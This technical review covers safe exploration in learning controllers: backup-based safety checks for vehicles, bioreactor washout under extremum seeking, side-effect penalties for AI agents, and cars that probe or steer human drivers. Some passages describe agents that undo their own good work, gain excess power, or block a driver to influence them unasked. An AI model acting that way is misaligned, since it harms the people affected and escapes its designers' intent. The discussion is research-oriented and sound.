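The safety proof is an induction over decisions. At the first decision, the vehicle is inside a backup tube that leads safely to the goal. Suppose it is also inside such a tube at some later decision. If the vehicle follows the backup, it stays in the tube. If it carries out a manoeuvre, it stays in the manoeuvre's tube, which is also clear of obstacles, and then returns to the backup. Either way, it is inside a safe backup tube at the next decision. The parameter set can only shrink, so an old backup stays valid even if the planner finds no better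 one.

The 2025 return condition is slightly too weak for this argument because it makes the planned manoeuvre end exactly on the planned backup, but the real vehicle may be anywhere in the manoeuvre's tube. If that tube is a metre wide at its end and the backup's tube is narrower, the vehicle could finish outside the backup's tube, where the guarantee does not hold. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) requires the whole end of the manoeuvre's tube to fit inside the backup's. It also explicitly assumes that the planner can always find a new backup whose tube contains the vehicle.

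The budget guarantee has its own proof by induction, which assumes that shrinking the parameter set never raises the cost of the backup. In the 2026 version, the budget covers only the extra cost of exploring. A manoeuvre predicted to cost less than the backup counts as zero, so it does not add to the budget for later exploration. The budget is an upper limit on the exploration cost a vehicle may plan for, whereas the square-root law for prices gives a lower limit on what a seller can expect to lose by learning. Naveed and colleagues point out that the budget limits only the predicted cost, because the actual cost depends on the unknown parameters and disturbances. Unlike the safety guarantee, the cost guarantee does not cover every parameter value in the set.

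### A harmless probe that fails the check

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 45 metres from a wall that blocks the road. Its tyres can accelerate or brake it by at most b metres per second squared, and the planner knows only that b lies between 2 and 8. The backup plan is to brake. Stopping takes v²/(2b) metres, which is at most 25 here, so the car is safe.

The planner considers accelerating at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds. Wheel slip would show that b is below 3. The manoeuvre itself harms nothing, because it ends short of the wall with or without slip. With good grip, the vehicle ends at 16 metres per second, 19 metres from the wall. If b is 2, the wheels slip and it ends at 14 metres per second, 21 metres from the wall. Stopping from that speed would take 49 metres, so the planner must reject the manoeuvre.

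If b is really 8, the car would have stopped in 16 metres, with 3 to spare, but the planner has no evidence of this and so cannot rely on it. If the car had braked hard for half a second earlier in the trip and found that b is at least 7, the planner could have capped the stopping distance at 18.3 metres, and the rule would have allowed the same manoeuvre. The rule therefore favours starting with probes that are easy to recover from.

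The refusal also depends on which backup the designer chose. A planner whose only backup is braking would still refuse even if a side road led off before the wall. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general source of excessive caution, since such filters test whether the backup is feasible, not whether the original plan would have remained safe.

### What exploration cost and what it saved

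In 2025, Naveed and colleagues tested the method on two simulated quadrotors. The baseline always planned for the worst case and never learned. The budget capped total cost at 110% of the baseline's.

The first quadrotor had one unknown drag coefficient. A six-second manoeuvre helped narrow its interval by 88%, and the mission cost was 82.5% of the baseline. The second quadrotor had two unknown coefficients, one for drag proportional to speed and one for drag proportional to the square of speed. Their intervals narrowed by 34% and 88.8%, and the mission cost was 81.3% of the baseline. This quadrotor learned less about its first coefficient because it flew through a narrow corridor, where many proposed manoeuvres failed the safety check.

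Mission cost fell because better knowledge of the drag allowed less cautious plans. But comparing against a baseline that never learns overstates the benefit of exploration, since ordinary flight also reveals drag. The 2026 simulations include a passive learner, which updates its parameter set without flying special manoeuvres, and a method with a weighted information bonus. The table gives mission cost as a percentage of the cost without learning.

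| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | 70.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Weighted bonus | 91.3 | 81.5 | 80.8 |
| Gatekeeper with exploration | 64.1 | 77.7 | 77.2 |

Passive learning alone achieved about 80% of gatekeeper's saving in the first scenario and at least 95% of it in the others. The weighted bonus narrowed the drag interval the most in every scenario, by more than 99.8%, but the extra knowledge was not worth the exploration needed to gain it.

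Gatekeeper used none of its exploration budget in the first scenario, about 6% in the second and less than 1% in the third. In the first, the planner expected its informative manoeuvres to cost no more than the backup, so exploring required none of the budget even before it produced any savings. The budget never came close to restricting the vehicle, so the results provide little evidence of how the method performs with a tight budget.

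Learning made a larger difference in simulated car racing, where the unknown was the friction between tyres and road. The April 2026 version of the paper reports ten trials of up to ten laps for each method. The true friction coefficient was 0.9, but the controllers started with a value drawn at random between 0.2 and 2.0. A fast controller with no safety check averaged 5 seconds a lap but completed only three trials safely, all of which started with a value close to the true one. The same controller with the gatekeeper check and no exploration was safe in all ten trials but averaged 15.7 seconds, little better than the 17 seconds of the slow backup, which follows the middle of the track.

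With exploration, the car was also safe in all ten trials. Its first laps took 17 to 18 seconds and its last laps took 6.5 to 7.7 seconds. It used 23.8% of its exploration budget. Here too, the comparison does not separate the effect of exploration from that of passive learning, because the controller without exploration did not learn at all.

The racing guarantee is weaker than the quadrotor's. The planner simulates each plan many times instead of building a tube. It draws the friction values for these runs from the remaining set and accepts the plan if nearly all the runs are safe. But the real friction is not redrawn for each plan. If it is among the worst 1% of values in the set, a plan that passes with a 1% tolerance may be certain to fail. A controller with the same check and a weighted bonus broke the limits in two of its ten trials. Even ten safe trials out of ten are compatible with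 a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Where the assumptions hold

The method needs equations of the right form. Suppose a quadrotor has both kinds of drag but its model contains only the part that grows with v². The coefficient that fits the data then changes with speed. Measurements at several speeds may rule out every value, which would at least reveal the mistake. If the disturbance bound is large, a wrong value may still fit all the measurements, and the planner will use it to compute its tubes.

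A disturbance above the assumed bound can permanently exclude the true drag coefficient from the planner's set of possible values. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.3, the speed is 2 metres per second and the bound is 0.2. A gust that adds 0.6 to the measured deceleration raises it to 1.8, so the planner calculates a coefficient between 0.4 and 0.5. Because the set never grows, every later check omits the true value. The same happens from the start if the initial set does not contain the true value. A designer can guard against both errors with a wider initial set and a larger bound, but then fewer manoeuvres pass, and there may be no backup at all.

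These conditions are realistic for a quadrotor because engineers know its physics well and can bound its drag. Applying the method to an AI agent in an open environment is an extrapolation, and most of the assumptions fail there. Suppose an agent tries a new way of handling a company's customer accounts. No equation with a few unknown numbers describes how the customers will respond, and nobody can put a firm bound on outside events. The agent's list of hypotheses may also omit the true one, in which case a check against every remaining hypothesis would give false assurance.

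The exploration budget is easier to carry over to other agents, since a designer can cap the money or time that an agent spends on experiments. But the cap limits only the losses the designer counts. On Instacart, a cap on the retailers' lost revenue would not have limited what shoppers paid.

The agent can meet the safe-return requirement for some of its actions. Before changing the accounts, it can save a copy, test that restoring it works, and refuse any change for which the test fails. Restoring the copy recovers the records but does not recall a letter already sent to a customer, so sending letters would need its own backup or have to stay outside the experiment.

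## A bioreactor near collapse: probes that cannot be undone

A living culture cannot be reset to an earlier state. In a continuous bioreactor, microorganisms grow in a stirred tank while nutrient solution flows in and culture flows out at the same rate. The *dilution rate*, D, is this flow rate divided by the tank's volume. A higher dilution rate feeds the organisms better but also carries them away faster. If they cannot reproduce quickly enough to replace the ones that leave, the tank ends up holding only nutrient solution, which engineers call *washout*.

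### Two stable states at one flow rate

Suppose the organisms grow at a rate of

μ(S) = S/(1 + S + S²/4) per hour,

where S is the nutrient concentration in the tank. More nutrient speeds up growth until S reaches 2, then slows it down, because too much is toxic. The feed has a concentration of 10, and each unit of nutrient turns into one unit of organisms, x. The tank then follows

dS/dt = D(10 − S) − μ(S)x,
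dx/dt = (μ(S) − D)x.

In a living steady state, the growth rate equals the dilution rate and x = 10 − S. The growth rate never exceeds 0.5, so no culture survives a constant dilution rate above that. Mairet and Gouzé (2015), in *Hybrid Control of a Bioreactor with Quantized Measurements*, prove that there is a second threshold at the growth rate in undiluted feed, here μ(10) = 0.278. At dilution rates below 0.278, the culture recovers from any start with some organisms in the tank. Between 0.278 and 0.5, the living state and washout are both stable, and the tank's history determines which one it settles in.

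The output, D times x, is the quantity of organisms leaving the tank. It peaks at 4.17 when D is 0.486, less than 3% below the edge at 0.5. Steady output at the edge is still 4.00, so a test just inside it shows a loss of only 4% from the peak, although the steady output falls to zero just beyond it.

At a dilution rate of 0.486, growth also equals dilution at S = 2.8, but this state is unstable. If the nutrient concentration rises above 2.8, growth slows, so more nutrient goes uneaten, which slows growth further.

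In *Optimizing bioreactors by extremum seeking*, Wang, Krstić and Bastin (1999) simulated a search on a similar model, with its peak at 0.510 and its edge at 0.528 in their units. A search that began at 0.4 reached the peak, but one that began at 0.52, on the unstable branch, ended in washout. The paper states that washout is stable only above 0.520, but its equations give a threshold of 0.323, so the printed value is probably an algebra error. The difference matters for safety because the printed value implies that a culture at the peak has no stable washout state to fall into.

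### A short excursion and a long one

Suppose the first culture is at its best steady state and the controller raises the dilution rate from 0.486 to 0.55. Output jumps from 4.17 to 4.71 because the tank is still full of organisms, and stays above 4.17 for about 2.3 hours. Meanwhile the nutrient builds up, and after 3.2 hours S passes 2.8.

If the controller returns to 0.486 after two hours, S has reached only about 2.3 and the culture slowly recovers. If it returns after four hours, S is about 3.2. The organisms then grow at a rate of 0.474 but are washed out at 0.486, and the gap widens until no organisms are left. For most of the time in which returning to 0.486 would still have saved the culture, the measured output was above the highest level the reactor can sustain.

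An operator who notices in time can rescue the culture by cutting the flow rate below the culture's current growth rate. A flow rate below 0.278 works as long as any organisms survive, but no flow rate can restore the culture once they are all gone. Whether a probe is reversible therefore depends on which actions the agent has left. A controller that can only return to its old setting loses the ability to save the culture much earlier than one that can slow the flow further.

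Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, give a general rule for how far and how long a system can safely cross an edge of this kind. If R is the largest excess over the threshold and t the time spent above it, the system returns when

d R t² ≤ 16,

approximately. The constant d is the square of the system's recovery rate divided by its distance from the threshold, measured just below the threshold. For this reactor d is 8, so R t² must not exceed 2. A smooth excursion that peaks 0.02 above the edge may last 10 hours, and one that peaks at 0.005 may last 20.

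The rule holds for slow, shallow crossings. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, show that larger crossings leave less time than the rule gives. For a pulse that starts and ends abruptly, their formula gives 3.1 hours at 0.55, close to the 3.2 hours calculated directly. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) extends the analysis to a fast system driven by a slow one. There, too, a safe overshoot has to be smaller when the driver is slower.

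Ritchie and colleagues point out that random fluctuations can tip a system even if its setting never crosses the threshold. *Approximation of the Fokker-Planck equation of the stochastic chemostat* (2011) simulated a culture at a constant dilution rate, with no probing. The culture reached its productive state within 80 hours when there was no noise, but with noise it had a 13% chance of washing out by then.

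### The dither that convergence requires

Classical extremum seeking requires a slow dither so that the plant can settle, but slow crossings of the edge are the ones that kill the culture. Near its best state, this culture recovers from small disturbances with a time constant of about two hours, so a careful designer might let each swing take several days. If the dither has an amplitude of 0.03 around 0.486, it peaks 0.016 above the edge. By the inverse-square law, the culture then survives only if a full swing takes less than about 32 hours.

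Speeding up the dither causes a different failure. When the flow rises, more organisms leave at once, and the harm to the culture appears only later. If the culture recovers from small disturbances at a rate λ and the dither has a frequency ω, the part of the output that moves in step with a small dither is proportional to

1 − Dλ/(ω² + λ²).

For a very slow dither, this has the same sign as the true slope. But if ω is more than half of D, it is positive for any λ. A dither with a period shorter than about 25 hours therefore makes increasing the flow look beneficial at every steady state where the culture survives, and the search raises the flow until the culture washes out. With an amplitude of 0.03, only a narrow range of periods avoids both failures, and the designer cannot calculate that range without the growth curve.

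It helps to measure growth itself, as Mairet and Gouzé's controller does, for example through the gas the organisms give off. Growth does not jump when the flow rises, so its response has the right sign at any dither frequency. However, the signal fades near the edge of collapse, where the culture barely recovers and the designer most needs a warning.

A smaller dither also helps. With an amplitude of 0.01 around the best rate, the flow never exceeds 0.496, and the dither can be as slow as the designer likes. But to choose 0.01, the designer must know that the margin is 0.014, and the search must not drift upward. Wang, Krstić and Bastin kept their search slow for a similar reason. Tuning that sped up the climb from low flow rates was too aggressive when the search approached the peak from above, and the controller has no information about which side it is on.

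### What the convergence theorem assumes

The 2005 convergence theorem requires the plant to return to the same steady state at each setting, so it assumes that probes have no lasting effects. A bad probe then reduces output only while it lasts, and the controller can wait for the plant to settle and try again. The model culture violates this condition at settings between 0.278 and 0.5, a range that includes its best operating point.

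*On Extremum Seeking in Bioprocesses with Multivalued Cost Functions* (Bastin, Nešić and colleagues, 2009) tries the search on another reactor that violates it. An enzyme in the tank turns a substrate into a product, and excess substrate slows the reaction, so some flow rates have both a productive and a poor stable state. The search started on the poor branch and, with a dither of 0.003, moved along it to its end, jumped to the productive branch and climbed to the best point. It got stuck at the end of the poor branch when the dither was too small, and cycled between the branches indefinitely when the dither was 0.015.

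They conclude that the dither must be large enough to move the reactor to the better branch and small enough to keep it there, and they encourage practitioners to experiment with its size. This is reasonable advice for their reactor, which still makes product on the poor branch and so gives the search a slope to follow. But a washed-out culture has zero output at every flow rate, so its performance curve is flat and no dither of any size can bring it back.

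### Controllers that keep the culture alive

One remedy is to keep the culture alive with a separate control loop from the one that searches for the peak. Wang, Krstić and Bastin added a second, faster feedback loop that lowers the flow when the nutrient concentration rises above its recent average. This stabilised the unstable states just below the peak without moving them, and the search from 0.52, which had previously ended in washout, now reached the peak. The added loop requires measuring the nutrient as well as the output. *Extremum seeking via continuation techniques for optimizing biogas production in the chemostat* (2013) similarly separates stabilisation from the search, so the designer can use any standard optimisation method for the search.

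Mairet and Gouzé instead allow a high flow only when there is evidence that the culture is healthy. Their controller needs only a coarse reading of growth, such as low, medium or high. It sets a low flow at the lowest reading and increases it as the reading rises. The designer chooses each flow so that growth must increase until it reaches the next level, and Mairet and Gouzé prove that the culture then reaches the target from any start. A drop in growth automatically returns the reactor to a safer flow, much like the backup route in the gatekeeper method. They also recommend a target slightly below the peak, because every output available above the peak is also available below it, with less risk. But choosing the flows requires a model of growth, which extremum seeking was meant to avoid.

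Others slow the search. In *Stabilizing extremum seeking control applied to model-free bioprocess productivity optimization*, Dewasme and Vande Wouwer (2024) used the bounded search from the robot-arm section on a simulated culture. When they added 1% measurement noise, they reduced the tuning values to keep the culture away from washout. According to the method's formulas, this cut the flow setting's maximum rate of change to less than a quarter of its earlier value and the average speed of the search to about a tenth.

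Dewasme and Vande Wouwer (2020), in *Model-Free Extremum Seeking Control of Bioprocesses*, found only two real trials that optimised microalgae cultures. In one, which they ran themselves, a 13-litre tank reached its maximum productivity within four days of a ten-day run. This trial shows that the search can work on living organisms, but it is little evidence about cultures whose point of collapse is as close to the peak as it is in the model.

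### Measuring what a probe takes away

A designer who knows about washout can add a limit for it. AI researchers have looked for a penalty that would also cover damage the designer has not thought of. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much harder an agent has made it to reach other states of the world. Let R(s → z) be γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the fastest route from s to z takes and γ is slightly below 1. If no route exists, R is zero. The penalty is

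average over all states z of max(R(baseline → z) − R(current → z), 0),

where the baseline is the state the world would be in without the agent's action. The agent subtracts a multiple of this from its reward.

Suppose the reactor tank has only three states: full, thinned and washed out. A short excursion takes a full tank to thinned in one step, and a long one takes it to washed out. A thinned tank can become full or washed out in one step, but a washed-out tank stays washed out. Let γ be 0.9. After the short excursion, the full state is one step away instead of immediate, and no other state is harder to reach, so the penalty is (1 − 0.9)/3 = 0.03. After washout, the tank can no longer become full or thinned, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63, about nineteen times as large.

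Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which it does not pursue. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is

sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

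where ∅ means doing nothing. They also divide by a scaling factor, omitted here.

In the same three-state tank, suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step when the tank is full, and another gives 1 per step when it is washed out. Counting from the state each action leads to, an agent that does nothing could earn 10 on the first goal and 9 on the second. After a short excursion it could earn 9 on each, so the penalty is 1. After washout it could earn 0 and 10, so the penalty is 11. One unit of that 11 comes from the gain on the second goal, because the formula counts any change in what the agent could achieve.

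### Tests in small worlds

The early tests used grids of a few dozen squares. *AI Safety Gridworlds* included one in which an agent can push a box into a corner, where it stays, or take a longer path that leaves the box movable. Krakovna and colleagues used similar tasks and others with conveyor belts. They found that the penalty could discourage irreversible moves, but that with some baselines it produced new kinds of bad behaviour.

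Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli found that their penalty made agents cautious in similar worlds even with randomly generated auxiliary goals, so the designer did not have to list what was worth protecting. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for agents to complete their tasks while avoiding many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

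These results are old and come from agents far weaker than current ones. They show that the penalty can protect things the reward omits, in worlds where the agent can practise without limit.

Larger designs still use the idea as a component. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority. Deferring to humans and keeping impact low both rank above the task. He measures impact by extending attainable utility preservation to agents that see only part of their world. The paper proves limits on how often such an agent violates its safety properties when it has learned each objective with some error. Those limits apply to the objectives as he defines them, so they cover the damage people care about only if the impact measure captures it.

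### The choice of baseline

A penalty compares the world with a baseline, and each choice of baseline has a drawback. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent every change, including changes people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, such an agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that nobody eats it.

A baseline in which the agent never acted avoids this, but it can reward the agent for undoing its own good work. In another test, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. It then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues address this with a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from the current state onward, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving the vase alone once it is safe.

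The stepwise baseline creates a problem in the reactor. If "doing nothing" means keeping the current flow of 0.55, the baseline leads to washout, and the attainable-utility penalty would count against the action that saves the culture because that action changes the future most. If it means returning the flow to 0.486, the comparison is sensible until S passes 2.8. After that, the culture is lost under the baseline too, so continuing the excursion adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty for losing the culture therefore falls on the step that takes S past 2.8, and only if the agent correctly predicts what follows.

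### Many small effects

Because the baseline resets at every step, the agent also never compares its total effect with the world it started from. Suppose each of a hundred probes kills 1% of the remaining population of a slow-growing organism that the output does not depend on. The penalty at each step is small, but the hundred probes together leave about 37% of the original population. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats the choice of baseline as one of several design decisions with unsolved problems.

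One reply is to penalise each step heavily enough for the total to matter, since the agent adds up its penalties over time. This works if the agent can detect the effect of a single step, but a learned estimate of Q may be off by more than 1%. Another reply is to keep a fixed baseline and accept some risk that the agent will undo its own good work.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They reward the agent for remaining able to carry out tasks it might receive later, counting only those that would also have been possible under a baseline policy. This justifies the penalty, because the damage may matter to someone's next request. The method still requires a set of possible tasks, and it will not protect the slow-growing organism if none of those tasks involves it.

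### Penalties that block useful information

An informative probe often changes what an agent can do. If an operator learns that a culture tolerates a dilution rate of 0.49, many production goals become easier. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so a version that took the agent's beliefs into account would penalise the discovery. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that acquires far more power than its task needs is also dangerous. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it does not penalise harmless discoveries, but it also does not guard against an agent acquiring excess power.

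A penalty that is too large stops exploration. In the three-state tank, attainable utility preservation assigns a penalty of 1 to even the harmless excursion. At full weight, an agent that values the information at 0.5 will never probe. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty for the harmless probe falls to 0.1, so the agent will make it, but will refuse any washout that gains it less than 1.1. The designer has to find a weight low enough to allow harmless probes and high enough to deter washout, much as the accelerator's operators would have had to find the right weight for lost beam.

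More fundamentally, both penalties require the agent to predict what its action will do. The calculations for the three-state tank assumed the agent knew which excursion was short enough. An agent that has never seen a washout may estimate that holding 0.55 for four hours is much like holding it for two, and then neither penalty stops it. The agents in the small worlds learned such facts by repeatedly causing the damage in training.

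A simulator can provide that experience harmlessly if it models the point of collapse. Otherwise, an operator could grow the same organisms in a small second tank and let the agent wash that one out. The result would apply to the main tank only to the extent that the two cultures behave alike, so the operator would still need to keep the main tank's flow well below the rate at which the small one failed.

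## Cars that test other drivers and a helper that never sees the goal

Unlike a culture in a tank, a person can notice being tested and may then behave differently. Some agents probe people anyway because they need information that only those people have, such as whether a driver is paying attention or what a user wants.

### Edging into another driver's lane

A driver who wants to change lanes may test another driver by drifting slightly towards the next lane to see whether the driver there makes room. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues enabled a simulated autonomous car to plan such moves by itself.

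The car does not know the other driver's internal state φ, which in their tests is either attentive or distracted. It keeps a belief b(φ), a probability for each possibility, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reaction:

new b(φ) ∝ b(φ) · P(reaction | situation, car's action, φ).

This requires a model of each kind of driver. Sadigh and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from people driving in a simulator. To model a distracted driver, they lowered the weights on avoiding collisions. They assumed that a driver is exponentially less likely to choose an action as its reward falls.

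The car measures its uncertainty by the entropy H(b), which for two possibilities is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when the car is certain. It plans a few moves ahead to maximise the expected value of

H(b now) − H(b after) + λ · (driving reward),

where the driving reward includes avoiding collisions and λ sets its weight. The weighted sum stands in for the exact dual-control solution, which is too hard to compute.

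Suppose the car initially assigns equal probability to the other driver being attentive or distracted. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver keep their speed, so it gains no information. Suppose a gentle nudge makes an attentive driver slow down 80% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. The car then assigns an 80% probability to "attentive" if the driver slows down, or to "distracted" if the driver doesn't. Either way, it gains 0.28 bits. A harder nudge, with probabilities of 95% and 5%, gains 0.71 bits.

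If the gentle nudge lowers the driving reward by 1 and the harder one lowers it by 6, the gentle nudge scores higher when λ is 0.1 (0.18 against 0.11), but the harder one scores higher when λ is 0.05 (0.41 against 0.23). The weight λ therefore determines the size of the probe, and Sadigh and colleagues chose it by experiment. Because the information gain can never exceed 1 bit, a large enough collision penalty outweighs the gain from any probe that the model predicts will cause a collision.

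The model assumes that the driver knows the car's next few moves, but a nudge usually comes as a surprise, so a real driver may react later than the model predicts. The test is also most dangerous for the distracted drivers it is meant to detect, because the car identifies them by their failure to get out of its way.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried the system in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The autonomous car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. They paid attention to the road on some drives and played a game on a phone on others. For comparison, the car sometimes only watched them.

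Averaged over both versions of the car, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were significantly closer to the truth than the watching car's for both groups. When the driver seemed distracted, the probing car returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or backed out of the intersection.

This is reasonable evidence that real people's reactions to a probe reveal whether they are paying attention, though eight drivers is a small sample. It is weaker evidence about safety, because nobody in the simulator could get hurt and the participants knew they were in an experiment.

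### A driver who seems content to follow

An agent that only watches can also become confident in a wrong belief. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second but was following an autonomous car travelling at 20. If the autonomous car only watches, it sees the driver settle at about 20 and infers that the driver wants to go no faster. The greedy seller in the price experiments made the same mistake.

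The probing car alternated between watching and probing for five seconds each. It considered 30 possible desired speeds for the other driver and chose the actions it expected to change its belief the most. After 50 seconds, the speed it considered most likely was 23.56 metres per second, compared with 19.86 for the car that only watched. In a second simulation, the probing car estimated that the driver liked to keep a distance of 48 metres, while the watching car estimated 109. The average at that speed in data from an American highway is about 42 metres.

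The car then used its estimate to influence the driver. If the driver's desired speed seemed to be above 23 metres per second, the car slowed down in front of the driver near a gap in the faster lane until the driver moved over. The driver's speed rose by 20%. Wang and colleagues describe this as a better driving experience, but the car first blocked the driver, who had not asked for help.

No people took part. A formula with fixed preferences generated the driver's behaviour, and Wang and colleagues suggest relaxing that assumption in future work.

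### Learning and persuading in one manoeuvre

Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, combine the two phases. Their car estimates whether another driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative, and in what way. It minimises the sum of an information term and an influence term, which measures how far its predicted motion is from a target associated with safe, cooperative behaviour. (The printed information term has the wrong sign, and minimising it would increase uncertainty. This is probably a misprint.)

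They also replace the weighted safety reward with a constraint on *conditional value at risk*, the average penalty across the worst outcomes. For each way the other driver might behave, the car simulates 100 outcomes, averages the five largest penalties, and rejects an action if this average exceeds a limit. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 100 and every other outcome has a penalty of 0. One collision in 100 simulations gives an ordinary average of 1 but a conditional value at risk of 20. The measure gives rare disasters much more weight, although a limit of 25 would still permit this action.

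The car computes a separate action for each possible behaviour of the other driver, checks each action against the constraint, and carries out their average, weighted by how likely it believes each behaviour to be. This average may be unsafe even when every action in it is safe. For example, if the car could safely brake and merge behind the other vehicle, or accelerate and merge ahead of it, the average might keep it alongside.

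In 500 simulated runs of each scenario, the car using the new planner succeeded in 96% of lane merges and 94% of intersection crossings. The 2023 method succeeded in 82% and 78%, and the best of the three rivals in 92% and 88%. The new planner merged in 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 to 6.8 for the others. It also left a smaller gap to other cars, 7.6 metres compared with 8.1 to 9.8. Chakravarty and colleagues call the smaller gap deliberate and safe, but their simulated drivers reacted predictably to every probe. A real driver who misreads one would have less room to recover. In dense, fast traffic, the car could not probe effectively, and it sometimes committed to an unsafe path and crashed.

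At the intersection, the car's small forward movements also signalled that it intended to go first, and the other driver gave way. The result shows that the driver yields to a car that pushes in, but not whether the driver would have yielded anyway. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a similar concern about vehicles that talk to their own drivers. When a vehicle explains a manoeuvre or prepares someone to take control, it changes the behaviour it uses to infer that person's state, so established ways of estimating attention may no longer apply.

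### A helper that learns from actions alone

All these cars need a model of how drivers behave, but the method in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) works without one. The paper studies two agents who want to minimise the same cost function, which only one of them knows. The other, the helper, sees the first agent's actions but not the cost, its slope or any stated preference. For example, an exoskeleton can sense how its wearer moves but may not be able to directly measure the effort the wearer is trying to reduce.

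Let x be the person's action, u the helper's action and f(x, u) the hidden cost. As Isa, in a poster for *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, describes the algorithm, the helper begins each round by committing to a rule:

u = u₀ + νL(x − x₀).

Here (x₀, u₀) is the pair of actions at which the last round ended, L is a slope drawn from a fixed list, and ν is a gain. After the person has adapted to the rule for a while, the helper records the new pair of actions and starts another round from there with a newly drawn slope.

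Suppose the cost is ½x² + ½u², which is lowest when both actions are 0. Let ν be 1, and let the actions start at x = 0.2 and u = 0.6, where the cost is 0.2. In the first round the slope is 0, so the helper keeps u at 0.6. The person moves to x = 0, and the cost falls to 0.18.

In the second round the slope is 1, and the rule becomes u = 0.6 + x. The person's choice of x now affects the helper's action u too. The best choice is x = −0.3, which lowers u to 0.3 and the cost to 0.09. If the helper keeps alternating between the two slopes, the cost halves in every later round.

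The helper makes progress by giving the person partial control over its action. The person moves that action in the right direction while pursuing their own goal, and the helper keeps the result.

In this example, a helper that only watched could not learn which value of u is best, because the person would choose x = 0 whatever fixed action the helper took. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026) proves a more general limit on what a passive observer can infer about a person, however rational that person is.

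### When adaptive play converges

The theorem bounds the expected excess cost after k rounds by

ρᵏ · (excess cost at the start) + noise floor,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The noise floor is zero if the first agent optimises without randomness. The proof needs three assumptions.

The slope of the cost must not change abruptly. The cost must also satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires some positive constant μ such that, everywhere,

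½|∇f|² ≥ μ(f − lowest f).

The cost must therefore be steep wherever it is well above its minimum. This rules out plateaus and local minima, so the two-humped curve turned upside down would fail the condition.

The third assumption, subspace alignment, is that the helper's slopes let the person move in a useful direction often enough. In the example, suppose the helper used a slope of 1 again once x = −0.3 and u = 0.3. That point is already the best available under the rule, so the person would stay there and the cost would remain at 0.09 for as long as the helper repeated the slope.

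A small gain ν slows progress, while a large one amplifies noise. If the person's hand trembles by a distance e around the optimum and the slope is 1, the loss is ½(1 + ν²)e², so a gain of 1 doubles the loss from trembling compared with a gain of 0. Each round must also last long enough for the person to adapt, just as a slow dither must give the plant time to settle.

In principle the search has a safety advantage over a dither, which worsens performance during part of every swing. The previous pair of actions always remains available under the new rule, so a person who optimises perfectly never ends a round worse off. But the theorem does not limit how badly the person can perform while still adapting. Immediately after a change, a familiar movement has a different effect, and someone in an exoskeleton could stumble before learning the new rule.

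*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the person also observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant again sees only the person's actions. Its algorithms guarantee performance approaching a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. The stronger result for adaptive play therefore depends on its easier setting, a single smooth cost that stays the same throughout.

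### Eighty people and a circle

*A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) describes an experiment with 80 people recruited online. Each participant moved a mouse from side to side, trying to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's radius showed the cost from the example above.

The machine started from one of eight wrong estimates of the best pair of actions, with ten participants for each. There were ten rounds of two ten-second trials, one with a slope of 0 and one with a slope of 1. The machine averaged the actions over the last five seconds of each trial. In this earlier version of the algorithm, it took its new estimate of the person's best action from the slope-0 trial and its new estimate of its own best action from the slope-1 trial. The estimates converged quickly towards the optimum from all eight starting points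 and closely matched the simulations.

Three further experiments, with 20 people each, gave one or both sides a two-dimensional action. These also converged, but took more testing. When both actions had two dimensions, each round needed five 25-second trials, so ten rounds took about 21 minutes. The 2026 paper also reports convergence when the helper helped a reinforcement-learning agent balance a pole on a cart.

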